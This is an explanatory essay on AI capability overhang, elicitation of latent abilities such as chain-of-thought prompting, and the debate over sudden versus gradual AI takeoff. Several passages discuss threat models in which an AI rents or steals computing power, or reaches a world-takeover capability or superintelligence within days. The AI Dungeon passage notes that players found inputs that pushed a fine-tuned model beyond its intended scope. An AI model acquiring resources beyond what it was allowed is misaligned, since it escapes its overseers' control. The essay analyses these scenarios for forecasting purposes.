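# Unhobbling and Capability Overhang: Do Hidden AI Abilities Emerge Steadily or Suddenly?

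## What overhang, latent capability and unhobbling mean

In AI, an overhang is a stock of unused potential (chips, money or ability) that someone could draw on quickly. Some of that potential lies in language models themselves, as latent capabilities. These are things a model does not do by default but could do with a better method of use or a little more training. Elicitation means bringing them out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the term "unhobbling" in a 2024 essay for removing obvious limits on how a model can apply the ability it already has. Few researchers doubt that latent capabilities exist, but they disagree about whether these emerge in many small gains or in a jump when one missing improvement is added.

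### How a model comes to have abilities it does not show

Developers begin by feeding a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This is called pre-training, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers may then train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human has to judge it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that recent improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, though larger pre-training runs still helped.

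What happens while a model is answering can affect whether it gets a problem right. Suppose a bakery makes 60 rolls, sells two thirds of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many remain? A model that answers at once has to produce the number as its next word, and may well write 20 or 30. If it first writes that 40 rolls were sold in the morning, that 20 remained, and that half of 20 is 10, each step becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next, and the last step is easy. Asking a model to write out its working is called chain-of-thought prompting. The longer answer also takes more computation, and computation used while a model answers is called test-time compute. Software around the model, called a scaffold, can also supply tools (here, a calculator), a memory, and a loop in which the model can try something, check it and try again. *AI capabilities can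 be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) groups such techniques as post-training enhancements. It expresses the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed for the same improvement.

The best-known demonstration changed only the prompts, not the model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added one sentence, "Let's think step by step," before each answer from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. They then fed the model's working back to it and asked for the final number. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

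The sentence did little, however, for arithmetic that needs only one step, and accuracy on one set of common-sense questions fell slightly, from 68.8% to 64.6%. It also didn't bring out all of the model's ability, since accuracy on MultiArith reached 93.0% when Kojima and colleagues gave the model eight worked examples along with the question. With eight examples that showed only the answers, accuracy was 33.8%. So the hidden ability was real, but it was limited to a particular kind of problem, and its apparent size depended on how hard the researchers tried to find it.

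Developers no longer have to rely on the magic sentence, because they use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models that write out long chains of thought before answering by default. Making models larger can also reduce the need for elicitation. According to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Jack Clark said in April 2026 that work with existing models had led Anthropic to expect its next very large model, Mythos, to have built-in cybersecurity skills that earlier models had shown only with elicitation. If that pattern is common, good elicitation of current models shows roughly what the next model will do without it.

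### Four things that go by the name of overhang

The oldest use of "overhang" concerns hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone writes the software. Once one such system exists, many more probably follow. If the software comes while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a time.

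The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, has a similar entry, *Computing Overhang*, about new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The algorithmic gain shows that a large reserve of efficiency was unused, but the example is not evidence of a sudden release, because the gain averages roughly a doubling each year over the fifteen years and the entry gives only the endpoints.

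Another kind of overhang is money and chips that could be used to quickly scale up a known method. Andy Jones's 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?* raised this worry about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute, and considers what happens when a laboratory stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes. The laboratory might leap to where it would have been without the pause, or it might continue at its old rate from where it stopped. The post concludes that the result would be somewhere in between. One reason is that a very large run goes better for a team that has already learned from a run a tenth of the size, so money alone can't buy all of the missing progress.

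This stock also shrinks as companies use it. Few chips sit idle, though AI models may have plenty of unused ability. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months and that demand grows even faster. Rental prices for four-year-old chips, which had been falling, have begun to rise sharply.

Jack Clark used "overhang" in a sense closer to latent capability. In March 2023, in a passage that Simon Willison reposted, Clark wrote that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang". He argued that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying the model knew the full range of what it could do, and that people would spend years finding out. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which Clark co-wrote, explains how this can happen. A language model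 accepts any input on any subject, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody types the right thing. The paper's example is the video game *AI Dungeon*, whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that got the model to discuss any topic. Nobody can measure this kind of overhang in advance, and even as people draw it out, they see only the part they have found.

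By January 2026 OpenAI was using the same phrase in a different sense, for abilities that are well known but little used. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the idea kept coming up at that month's World Economic Forum in Davos.

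OpenAI's companion report, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), tries to measure the gap. It finds that among ChatGPT users on the same paid plan, the model generates seven times as much reasoning text for a user at the 95th percentile as for the median user. Among monthly active users of the business version, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. These figures describe users' habits. A sevenfold difference in reasoning text does not imply a sevenfold difference in ability, and OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of such a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet have a clear market.

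*Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), a LessWrong post, reported that researchers were already using the term in several ways. When the writer asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim means nothing unless the methods are specified. The post offered a possible standard definition, that a compute overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly grow, but still recommended avoiding the term or defining it each time. One commenter then listed seven other things they used it for.

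Confusing these stocks matters because each has a different bottleneck. Copying a program onto idle machines could take days. Scaling up a known method takes money and data centres. An undiscovered ability stays hidden until someone finds the right prompt, tool or training recipe, which might happen tomorrow in any of thousands of places. Little-used abilities come into wider use only when people change how they work. Evidence that one stock is large does not show that the others are, and an argument that one will be released suddenly may not apply to the others.

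### What would count as sudden

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of jumps in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it delivered ahead of schedule. Suppose the record on some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the machine is a 95-year discontinuity. The study classifies jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large.

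The answer depends on how one draws the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, came about 400 years early if one assumes that ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if their growth was already accelerating. Trends in AI are harder to draw because they are short and steep. For AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, AI Impacts had two years of earlier competition results to extrapolate from, and found no jump of more than ten years. A ten-year threshold is probably too high for a field that moves this fast, because a single change that brought AI progress forward by one or two years would already be a large event.

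A trend can also break without any jump. Suppose a new technique adds 20 units at once to the measure that rises by 2 units a year, and the old pace then resumes. This is a level shift, which leaves the measure a constant 20 units, or ten years of progress at the old pace, ahead of the old trend. If the technique instead adds nothing at first but doubles the pace to 4 units a year, the result is a slope change. After ten years the measure is also 20 units ahead, but the lead keeps growing. The measure has the same value in both cases at that point, so telling them apart takes several observations on either side of the break.

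Some past advances changed the pace of progress, and some also brought a sudden jump. After the printing press, the time European book production took to double fell from 104 years to 43. In 1987, a new superconducting material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

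Whether progress looks steady or sudden also depends on what is measured. Ganguli and colleagues show that a model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers scale the model up, while particular skills can appear abruptly. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.

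Smooth technical progress could in principle produce a jump in usefulness or economic value. A slightly better boat, for example, may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI being artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) argues for the reverse. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, makers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then see a jump in bullet speed but a much smaller one in value for money. The page acknowledges that this is theory and offers nuclear weapons as partial support, since they brought a vast leap in explosive energy per kilogram but not clearly one in cost-effectiveness.

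The argument assumes that people foresee the gain and pay for it. It doesn't cover an unexpected, inexpensive unlock such as "Let's think step by step", which nobody had to spend a hundred times more to use. But a 61-point gain on school arithmetic doesn't mean an equal gain in anything a business would pay for. Someone still has to check the work of a model that gets a fifth of the sums wrong, and OpenAI's usage figures suggest that many people don't use even reliable features. A release could therefore raise benchmark scores suddenly, while usefulness grows gradually and the economic effects arrive more slowly still.

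The amount of latent capability in a model is not enough to predict how fast it will emerge. Two models could have the same amount of hidden ability but improve at very different rates. In one, twenty separate limits each hold back a little, and engineers remove them one at a time over several years, so the model improves gradually. In the other, the limits depend on each other, so the first nineteen fixes achieve almost nothing and most of the improvement comes with the twentieth. The amount of latent capability also changes over time, because each new base model brings new abilities to draw out and makes some of the old ones routine.

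On the steady view, the release of hidden abilities looks like the first of those models. Many people work on elicitation all the time, most of their improvements are modest, and past trends in AI performance already include them. If this is right, no single change should put a broad set of measures more than several months ahead of the earlier trend, and removing any one technique should leave most of the total gain in place.

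On the sudden view, a few limits act as bottlenecks, and ability that ordinary tests can't detect builds up behind them. Removing one of these limits should then raise many measures together, within months, by as much as a year or more of progress at the earlier rate. A lasting change in the rate of progress fits neither the steady nor the sudden prediction neatly, because it could begin with a single discovery without producing a jump on any chart.

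## The case for sudden release

The argument for sudden release begins with the idea that potential capability can build up unused. Chips get cheaper, people publish more, and models gain knowledge and skill, even if every system still lacks something it needs for the work people most want done, such as original research. The longer it takes to find what is missing, the more capability there is to release.

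Sudden release requires a growing stock, but it also requires the parts to depend on each other, so that a system with all but one of them is nearly useless. Suppose a system's chance of success at a job is the product of four scores between 0 and 1. It gets 0.9 for knowledge, for reasoning and for speed, but 0.02 for learning from its own mistakes. The product is about 0.015, so the system almost always fails. Raising the weak score to 0.9 increases the product to 0.66, which is 45 times higher. If success depended on the average of the four scores instead, the same fix would raise it only from 0.68 to 0.9. Multiplication also hides earlier progress. While the weak score was still 0.02, doubling the knowledge score from 0.45 to 0.9 would have raised the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

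The last piece also has to work well when it arrives. If engineers improved the weak score in stages over several years, to 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.9, success would climb from 1.5% to 7%, 22% and 66%. That is fast, but everyone would see it coming. The piece also has to be easy to add, because a fix that requires new factories has to wait until people build them.

A large enough overhang could produce a jump without an AI that improves itself. Most of the writers who developed the argument also expected self-improvement, which would make any jump bigger.

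### The last gear and the idle hardware

The AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early statement of the missing-piece idea in his 2008 blog post *Hard Takeoff*. Chimpanzees and humans share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet there is a wide gap in what they can do. Yudkowsky took this gap as a hint that general intelligence might be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

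He called this only a light suggestion and gave good reasons to doubt it. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to accumulate, so the difference could be their combined effect. Evolution also can't leave out an essential part and add it later, because every ancestor had to be a viable animal. Engineers can spend years on a machine that does nothing until the last part goes in, so in this respect the comparison may understate the chance of a jump in AI. However, engineers need funding, and funders usually want to see something working.

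The post also has a hardware version of the argument. A processor of the time ran at two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mostly to make up for this slowness. If that is right, computers were already fast enough and lacked only the right program. Whoever found it could cause "a huge, discontinuous jolt" as high-level thinking moved to computer speed. The AI might then rent or steal many more machines. He noted that even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it improve only ten times faster, the speed-up would still be considerable.

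Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this situation a "computing overhang" in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* and argued that copies of the first general AI could soon outnumber people.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offered better evidence that hardware and algorithms increase each other's value. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less tissue. If extra thinking were worth little, brains would shrink and the body would use the energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. A better AI algorithm might do the same for every chip already in use. Yudkowsky admitted that we can infer very little from this about the size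 of the effect. The growth also took millions of years, so it supports the idea that hardware and algorithms work in combination, but not that only one of them was missing.

The same paper uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a threshold works. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. Enrico Fermi had calculated that his pile in Chicago would pass this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, although the bricks in the 57th were not special. An ordinary addition can therefore start exponential growth if there is feedback, which in AI would mean a system that uses its gains to improve itself further. Yudkowsky worried that an incautious group, excited by early results from such a system,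 might try running it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question as an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the equation is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance falls by a factor of 100, the same effort brings progress 100 times faster. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be very low if a single key insight came last, when much else was ready. An AI that had learned to read could also absorb the internet quickly, and its owners could buy many times more hardware. He thought AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it within years at most, and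 possibly within days. *Superintelligence 27*, which discusses a later chapter of his book, adds that faster hardware progress would probably increase the overhang and so speed up the intelligence explosion.

One participant in the reading group asked why a human-level AI that could read quickly would not already have read most of the internet on the way to becoming that good. The same question applies to hardware, since a team that could cheaply improve a weak system with more chips would already have done so. Another participant answered that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources, but conceded that this only replaces one question with another. We would still need to know why the ability to use them arrives all at once, which the amount of available text and hardware does not explain.

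The objection has proved right about text. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could do most intellectual work, so the first capable ones had no large store of unread text to draw on. A single late insight remains possible, although the discussion in *Superintelligence 6* includes the complaint that this rarely happens on a large scale and that one could make the same argument about any project. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a related doubt in his late-2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He imagined a company that expected its costs to fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries, and asked what it would take to convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance.

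### A prediction with a deadline

Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* is a useful test because it made a numerical prediction with a short deadline. In July 2020, the money and chips were already available, but people had not yet realised that language models were worth spending them on. Jones thought GPT-3 would convince them.

GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing, plus perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, a combined total that Jones rounded to $100 billion. At GPT-3's price, a model with 100 times the computing would have cost $500 million, or half a percent of the three companies' annual spending. Cheaper hardware offered at least another factor of ten. The estimate for GPT-3 assumed chips at $10,000 each, and on paper a $1,000 consumer graphics card could do the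 same computation for about a fortieth of the price, though Jones suspected that other bottlenecks would keep the savings smaller. Models seemed able to grow by 100 to 1,000 times, and Jones expected projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

Several of the obstacles the post considered look more serious in hindsight than they did to Jones. The chips behind GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A single project 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's supply, and Jones had several companies in mind. Connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500 might also require new algorithms, which could take more than months to test. The scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing, were also in doubt. OpenAI's researchers expected theirs to break down at around 10,000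 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computation, and one commenter put GPT-3 at about 3,600. By those figures, the formulas would stop being reliable before computation had tripled. Jones guessed that the limit came from the short passages of text in the experiments. Together, these obstacles suggested a longer wait, even with willing buyers.

Nine months later, a commenter pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones replied that the post now seemed "pretty 'shrill'" and that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Jones still saw a substantial chance of something ten times larger within 18 months of the original post, but thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely in that time.

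Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety after seeing GPT-3, and identified the mistake as assuming that others would react nearly as strongly. Jones didn't know of anyone else who had made a similar change. The money was still there, but persuading the people who controlled it was much harder than Jones had thought.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had given reasons to expect this in the same thread. Gwern thought the research group Google Brain was too focused on practical products, while DeepMind, its sister laboratory, expected to reproduce the brain one module at a time. Only OpenAI was betting on scale. Its rivals could afford to copy it but lacked "the courage of their convictions". About two years after the post, Gwern reported that both Google groups had moved enormously towards scaling.

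The overhang was real, but Jones was wrong to assume it would be used as soon as someone demonstrated it. Someone had to convince executives, obtain the chips and work out how to connect them. This is strong evidence against expecting companies to release money quickly. The evidence matters less for latent ability in a finished model, since trying a new prompt doesn't require board approval or $500 million. Large AI companies also no longer need convincing that scale works, so one cause of the delay has weakened.

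### Models that are superhuman in parts

Yudkowsky anticipated the current form of the argument in a footnote to his 2013 paper. He wrote that AI might get far ahead of lizards in some respects and still lack one vital thing that mice have. His example was a system that finds large prime numbers much faster than a lizard but can't eat cheese.

Today's models fit this description better than anything available in 2013. They have more knowledge than any person across most subjects, can process very long texts at once, and work much faster than people. On the missing-piece view, they still lack an ingredient of general intelligence. A common candidate is continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after release and retain what was learned. Without it, even a highly skilled model with good notes starts every task like a new employee. The first system to have the missing ingredient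 would also have all the strengths of earlier models. It could be as primitive for its type as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was for a language model, and still outperform every person.

Yudkowsky guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence is zero to two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models. If no breakthrough is needed, models should improve step by step from the level of an intern to that of a leading researcher, and each step would require a huge industrial effort that governments could see and regulate. If one is needed, the decisive step could be a single researcher's idea, and regulators would have very little to monitor.

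This version avoids the problem that made Jones's forecast fail, because the stock is already inside trained models and working data centres. It also partly answers the reading group's objection. Developers have already used the text and the chips, but the resulting skills may not yet work together.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the last piece will work well from the start. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. A first attempt at continual learning would probably help a little with some tasks and fail at others. In the example with four scores, that would raise the weak one from 0.02 to 0.1, not to 0.9. Laboratories also smooth progress by testing new ideas on small models first, though their infrequent, very large training runs can make it more uneven. One commenter who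 made these points still gave a roughly 10% chance to a breakthrough that takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within about a month. The commenter gave about 40% to the milder possibility that very powerful AI arrives during a period of much faster progress that began with an idea less than a year old.

Breakthroughs could account for a larger share of progress if ordinary progress slows. Another commenter expected computing growth to slow to about a third of its rate after 2028–2030, as funding and chip-making capacity reach their limits. Small algorithmic improvements would also slow, because researchers need computing power for their experiments.

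### A brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes a more extreme scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), one he associates especially with Yudkowsky. In this scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Many AI safety researchers now treat this as absurd or already disproved, but Byrnes still finds something close to it plausible.

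Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent, however much developers scale them. He thinks another kind of AI could, and his evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the same unmodified brain invented farming, computers and rockets. He guesses that an AI with a similar algorithm could learn and run on something like one gaming graphics card. Once researchers understood the algorithm's outline, they could take many of the remaining details from the 100,000 or so neuroscience papers already published.

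The stock in this argument, as in 2008, is hardware and published knowledge, not latent ability in language models. If Byrnes is right, even perfect elicitation of today's models would give little warning. The hardware part of the stock has grown. By one estimate in the thread under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost around $5 million in 2020. A commenter on Byrnes's post put the 2025 cost of the same number of operations at about $200,000, and estimated that a human brain performs roughly that many operations in a lifetime. More people can therefore afford to experiment at this scale.

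It is much less certain that anyone will find the algorithm, or find it all at once. Neuroscientists have looked for a long time without success, and several commenters doubted that the algorithm is as simple as Byrnes supposes. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have made them years earlier, though he offers exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. A compact design exists in nature, so one is possible, but that gives little reason to think that researchers will go from no useful version to a complete one in weeks.

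In the most detailed reply, the writer quantified these doubts, giving about a 3% chance that a small team with computing equivalent to fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone larger had built powerful AI. The estimate assumed that other groups were not deliberately holding back. The writer also treated the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence, about two to one, for gradual progress over the basement scenario, because only the gradual view predicted it.

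The same commenter took a broader kind of surprise more seriously, a huge jump in capability. They defined this as at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. That implies a factor of about 20 per year, though the commenter cautioned that the conversion might not mean much if current methods have limits that more computing can't remove. They put the chance of such a jump at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before extremely advanced superintelligence. A jump of at least one year, or about 20-fold, must be at least as likely as a two-year jump. The commenter considered the huge jump unlikely but thought that people working in AI safety somewhat underrate it.

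AI could also improve very quickly without a missing piece being found. The commenter estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who does better than 84% of people. Around human level, each tenfold increase might instead add four to six standard deviations. The commenter thought that making a human brain ten times larger might add about four standard deviations, once the brain had adapted. A 400-fold increase is 2.6 factors of ten, so it would add 2.6 standard deviations at the current rate and between 10 and 16 at the higher one. At the higher rate, AI could pass through the whole range of human ability in months or perhaps weeks without any single discovery, because each increase in compute would bring a larger improvement.

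## The case for steady accumulation

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued against jumps in general, on the grounds that poor versions come before good ones. It is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone builds the worse version first. If that version is almost as useful, the better one adds only a little. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that this reasoning seems to have a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Researchers at AI Impacts similarly think large jumps are extremely rare in technology generally. They have not seen a convincing argument that AI is more likely to produce one, though they consider the question open.

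Steady progress would still be fast. Christiano's test is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even the gradual path would be far faster than anything people have lived through. Christiano's argument rules out a world that looks ordinary until one system changes everything.

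Competition brings the worse version out early. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated, Christiano imagines a group that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He reasons that it would almost certainly have been worthwhile to raise half as much six months earlier for an AI that could merely transform the world, because six months of profits would be enormous. The same pressure should lead developers to take easy gains early, since nobody has a reason to leave them for a rival.

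Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version nearly always exists, but denied that it must be nearly as useful. A program can contain 19 of the 20 insights it needs and fall far short of 95% of the performance. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which in his view added little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. He also asked which cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. As in the example with four multiplied scores, a system can be nearly complete as engineering and still be almost worthless to a buyer.

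The two also interpret the gap between chimpanzees and humans differently. Christiano calls it the best argument for a jump, but a weak one. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so we can learn little from their uselessness at both about an almost-human mind built to be useful. Yudkowsky answered that what evolution selected for doesn't matter, because the jump happened and so must be possible, by whatever process.

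In the debate, Christiano replied that a jump depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal. He thought they usually build it somewhat before. His example was Codex, then OpenAI's new programming model, which he considered an impressive demonstration but not yet useful. He expected a series of poor coding assistants, each a little better than the last. He also argued that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. That could explain the sharp rise in Go after DeepMind put a large team on the problem, but it also limits his prediction of smooth progress to areas where many people are already trying hard.

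### Would a large unlock lie unused?

Christiano's argument should apply well to latent capability, because new prompts and scaffolds are quick to try. If an easy change would make an existing model much better, companies that sell access to models and their customers all have a strong reason to look for it. Large, easy improvements should therefore be found soon, and the remaining ones should be either modest or hard to find.

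The obvious reply is that people do overlook easy things. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, but Kojima and colleagues didn't publish "Let's think step by step" until almost two years later, in 2022. If such a simple prompt could go unreported for that long, other easy techniques could too.

The two-year gap overstates how much this ability was neglected, however. Some users got GPT-3 to write out its reasoning within about two months of its release, but few people had access to the model and the technique did not yet work very well. Davidson and colleagues recount that researchers in 2021 had a model write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering, and that another group showed in 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Kojima and colleagues' single sentence was a simpler version of an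 idea that others were already using. They also tested a later GPT-3 model that had been trained further, and chain-of-thought prompting usually helps more capable models more, so some of the ability they found may not have existed in 2020.

This history looks more like Christiano's pattern than the short version does, with a poor technique first and better ones following. But it isn't very reassuring, because a method that needed no money or equipment still took well over a year to go from a hobbyist's trick to a result most researchers knew about. Competition shortened the delay but didn't eliminate it, and relatively few people were competing at the time. If easy gains typically go unused for a year or so, several could be available at any moment, and people may not find them one at a time.

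How much this matters depends on how large such gains usually are. A single overlooked trick would count against steady accumulation if it were worth several years of ordinary progress, but not if it were worth a few weeks.

### Putting different gains on one scale

Until late 2023 nobody had compared the sizes of these gains systematically. Ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as the common scale because it reliably improves models across many tasks. They calculated each compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, in four steps:

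1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a plain model would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: CEG = *C′* ÷ *C*.

Both models should make the best possible use of their training compute, or the comparison will be misleading. A CEG of 1 means the enhancement had no effect.

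Step 3 is the difficult one, because somebody has to have trained the larger plain model. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published papers instead of running experiments, so they could often give only a minimum for the CEG. In one of those papers, OpenAI researchers had a model write 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second copy, trained to spot correct solutions, picked the best. A version with 6 billion parameters beat a plain one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The CEG is therefore more than 26, but this result doesn't show how much more.

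Where a paper reported scores for models of different sizes, a line through those scores gave an estimate of how much extra training compute would match an improvement. A later OpenAI paper improved the answer-picking model by having people mark each step of a solution, not just the final answer, which added 8 percentage points. In the same paper, about 200 times as much training compute had added 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 200 raised to the power 8/20, or about 8 times as much training compute. This estimate relies heavily on the straight line, which is drawn through only two points.

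The survey divides enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing many answers and selecting one) and data (producing better material for fine-tuning). The table gives one example of each, with figures from Davidson and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
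| Tools | Toolformer, which can use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions; about 1 on translation | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on some reasoning tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and scores alternative courses of action | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
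| Solution choice | Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Orca, a small model that learned from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Same |

Most of the enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%, although one group used about 10% to train a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers.

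Companies look hard for such gains because they can cost far less than a larger training run. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. A run five times as large would cost $250 million, while fine-tuning at 1% of the original cost would take $500,000. Salaries would add to the cost of fine-tuning, which might help with only one kind of task. Even so, the difference is so large that a big company seems unlikely to knowingly pass up such a gain.

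The last column of the table shows that techniques with higher CEGs tended to cost more, either in fine-tuning or in use. Having a model write 100 answers and a second model grade them all takes about 200 times as much compute as having one model answer once. Part of what looks like hidden ability is therefore extra test-time compute, which somebody has to pay for on every question. That expense may not matter to a researcher who wants to show that a model can do something, but it will matter to a company with millions of users.

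### Six changes to one model

Most papers in the survey introduced one technique and reported its effect. DeepMind's work on AlphaCode, a 2022 system for solving competitive programming problems, is more informative because its researchers added six changes one after another and measured the result each time. The system writes thousands of candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem, and submits ten of the rest. A problem counts as solved if any of the ten is correct. Before any of the changes, a model with a billion parameters solved 6.7% of problems with 1,000 candidates per problem.

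The first change added a training exercise, filling in hidden pieces of text, and the solve rate was 6.6%. Tempering, which adjusts how sharply the model concentrates its predictions during training, raised it to 7.7%. The third change told the model each problem's topic and difficulty, and the rate fell to 6.8%. The fourth, value conditioning, labeled the programs in the training data as correct or incorrect so that the model could learn from failed attempts without imitating them, and the rate jumped to 10.6%. GOLD, a reinforcement-learning method, raised it to 12.4%. Finally, the researchers grouped programs that behaved alike and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups, and the rate was 12.2%.

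The total gain is 5.5 percentage points. Value conditioning contributed 3.8 of them, or 69%, and GOLD contributed another 1.8. The other four changes combined reduced the gain by 0.1 points. The improvement therefore came from two of the six changes, which a reader couldn't tell from the first and last figures alone.

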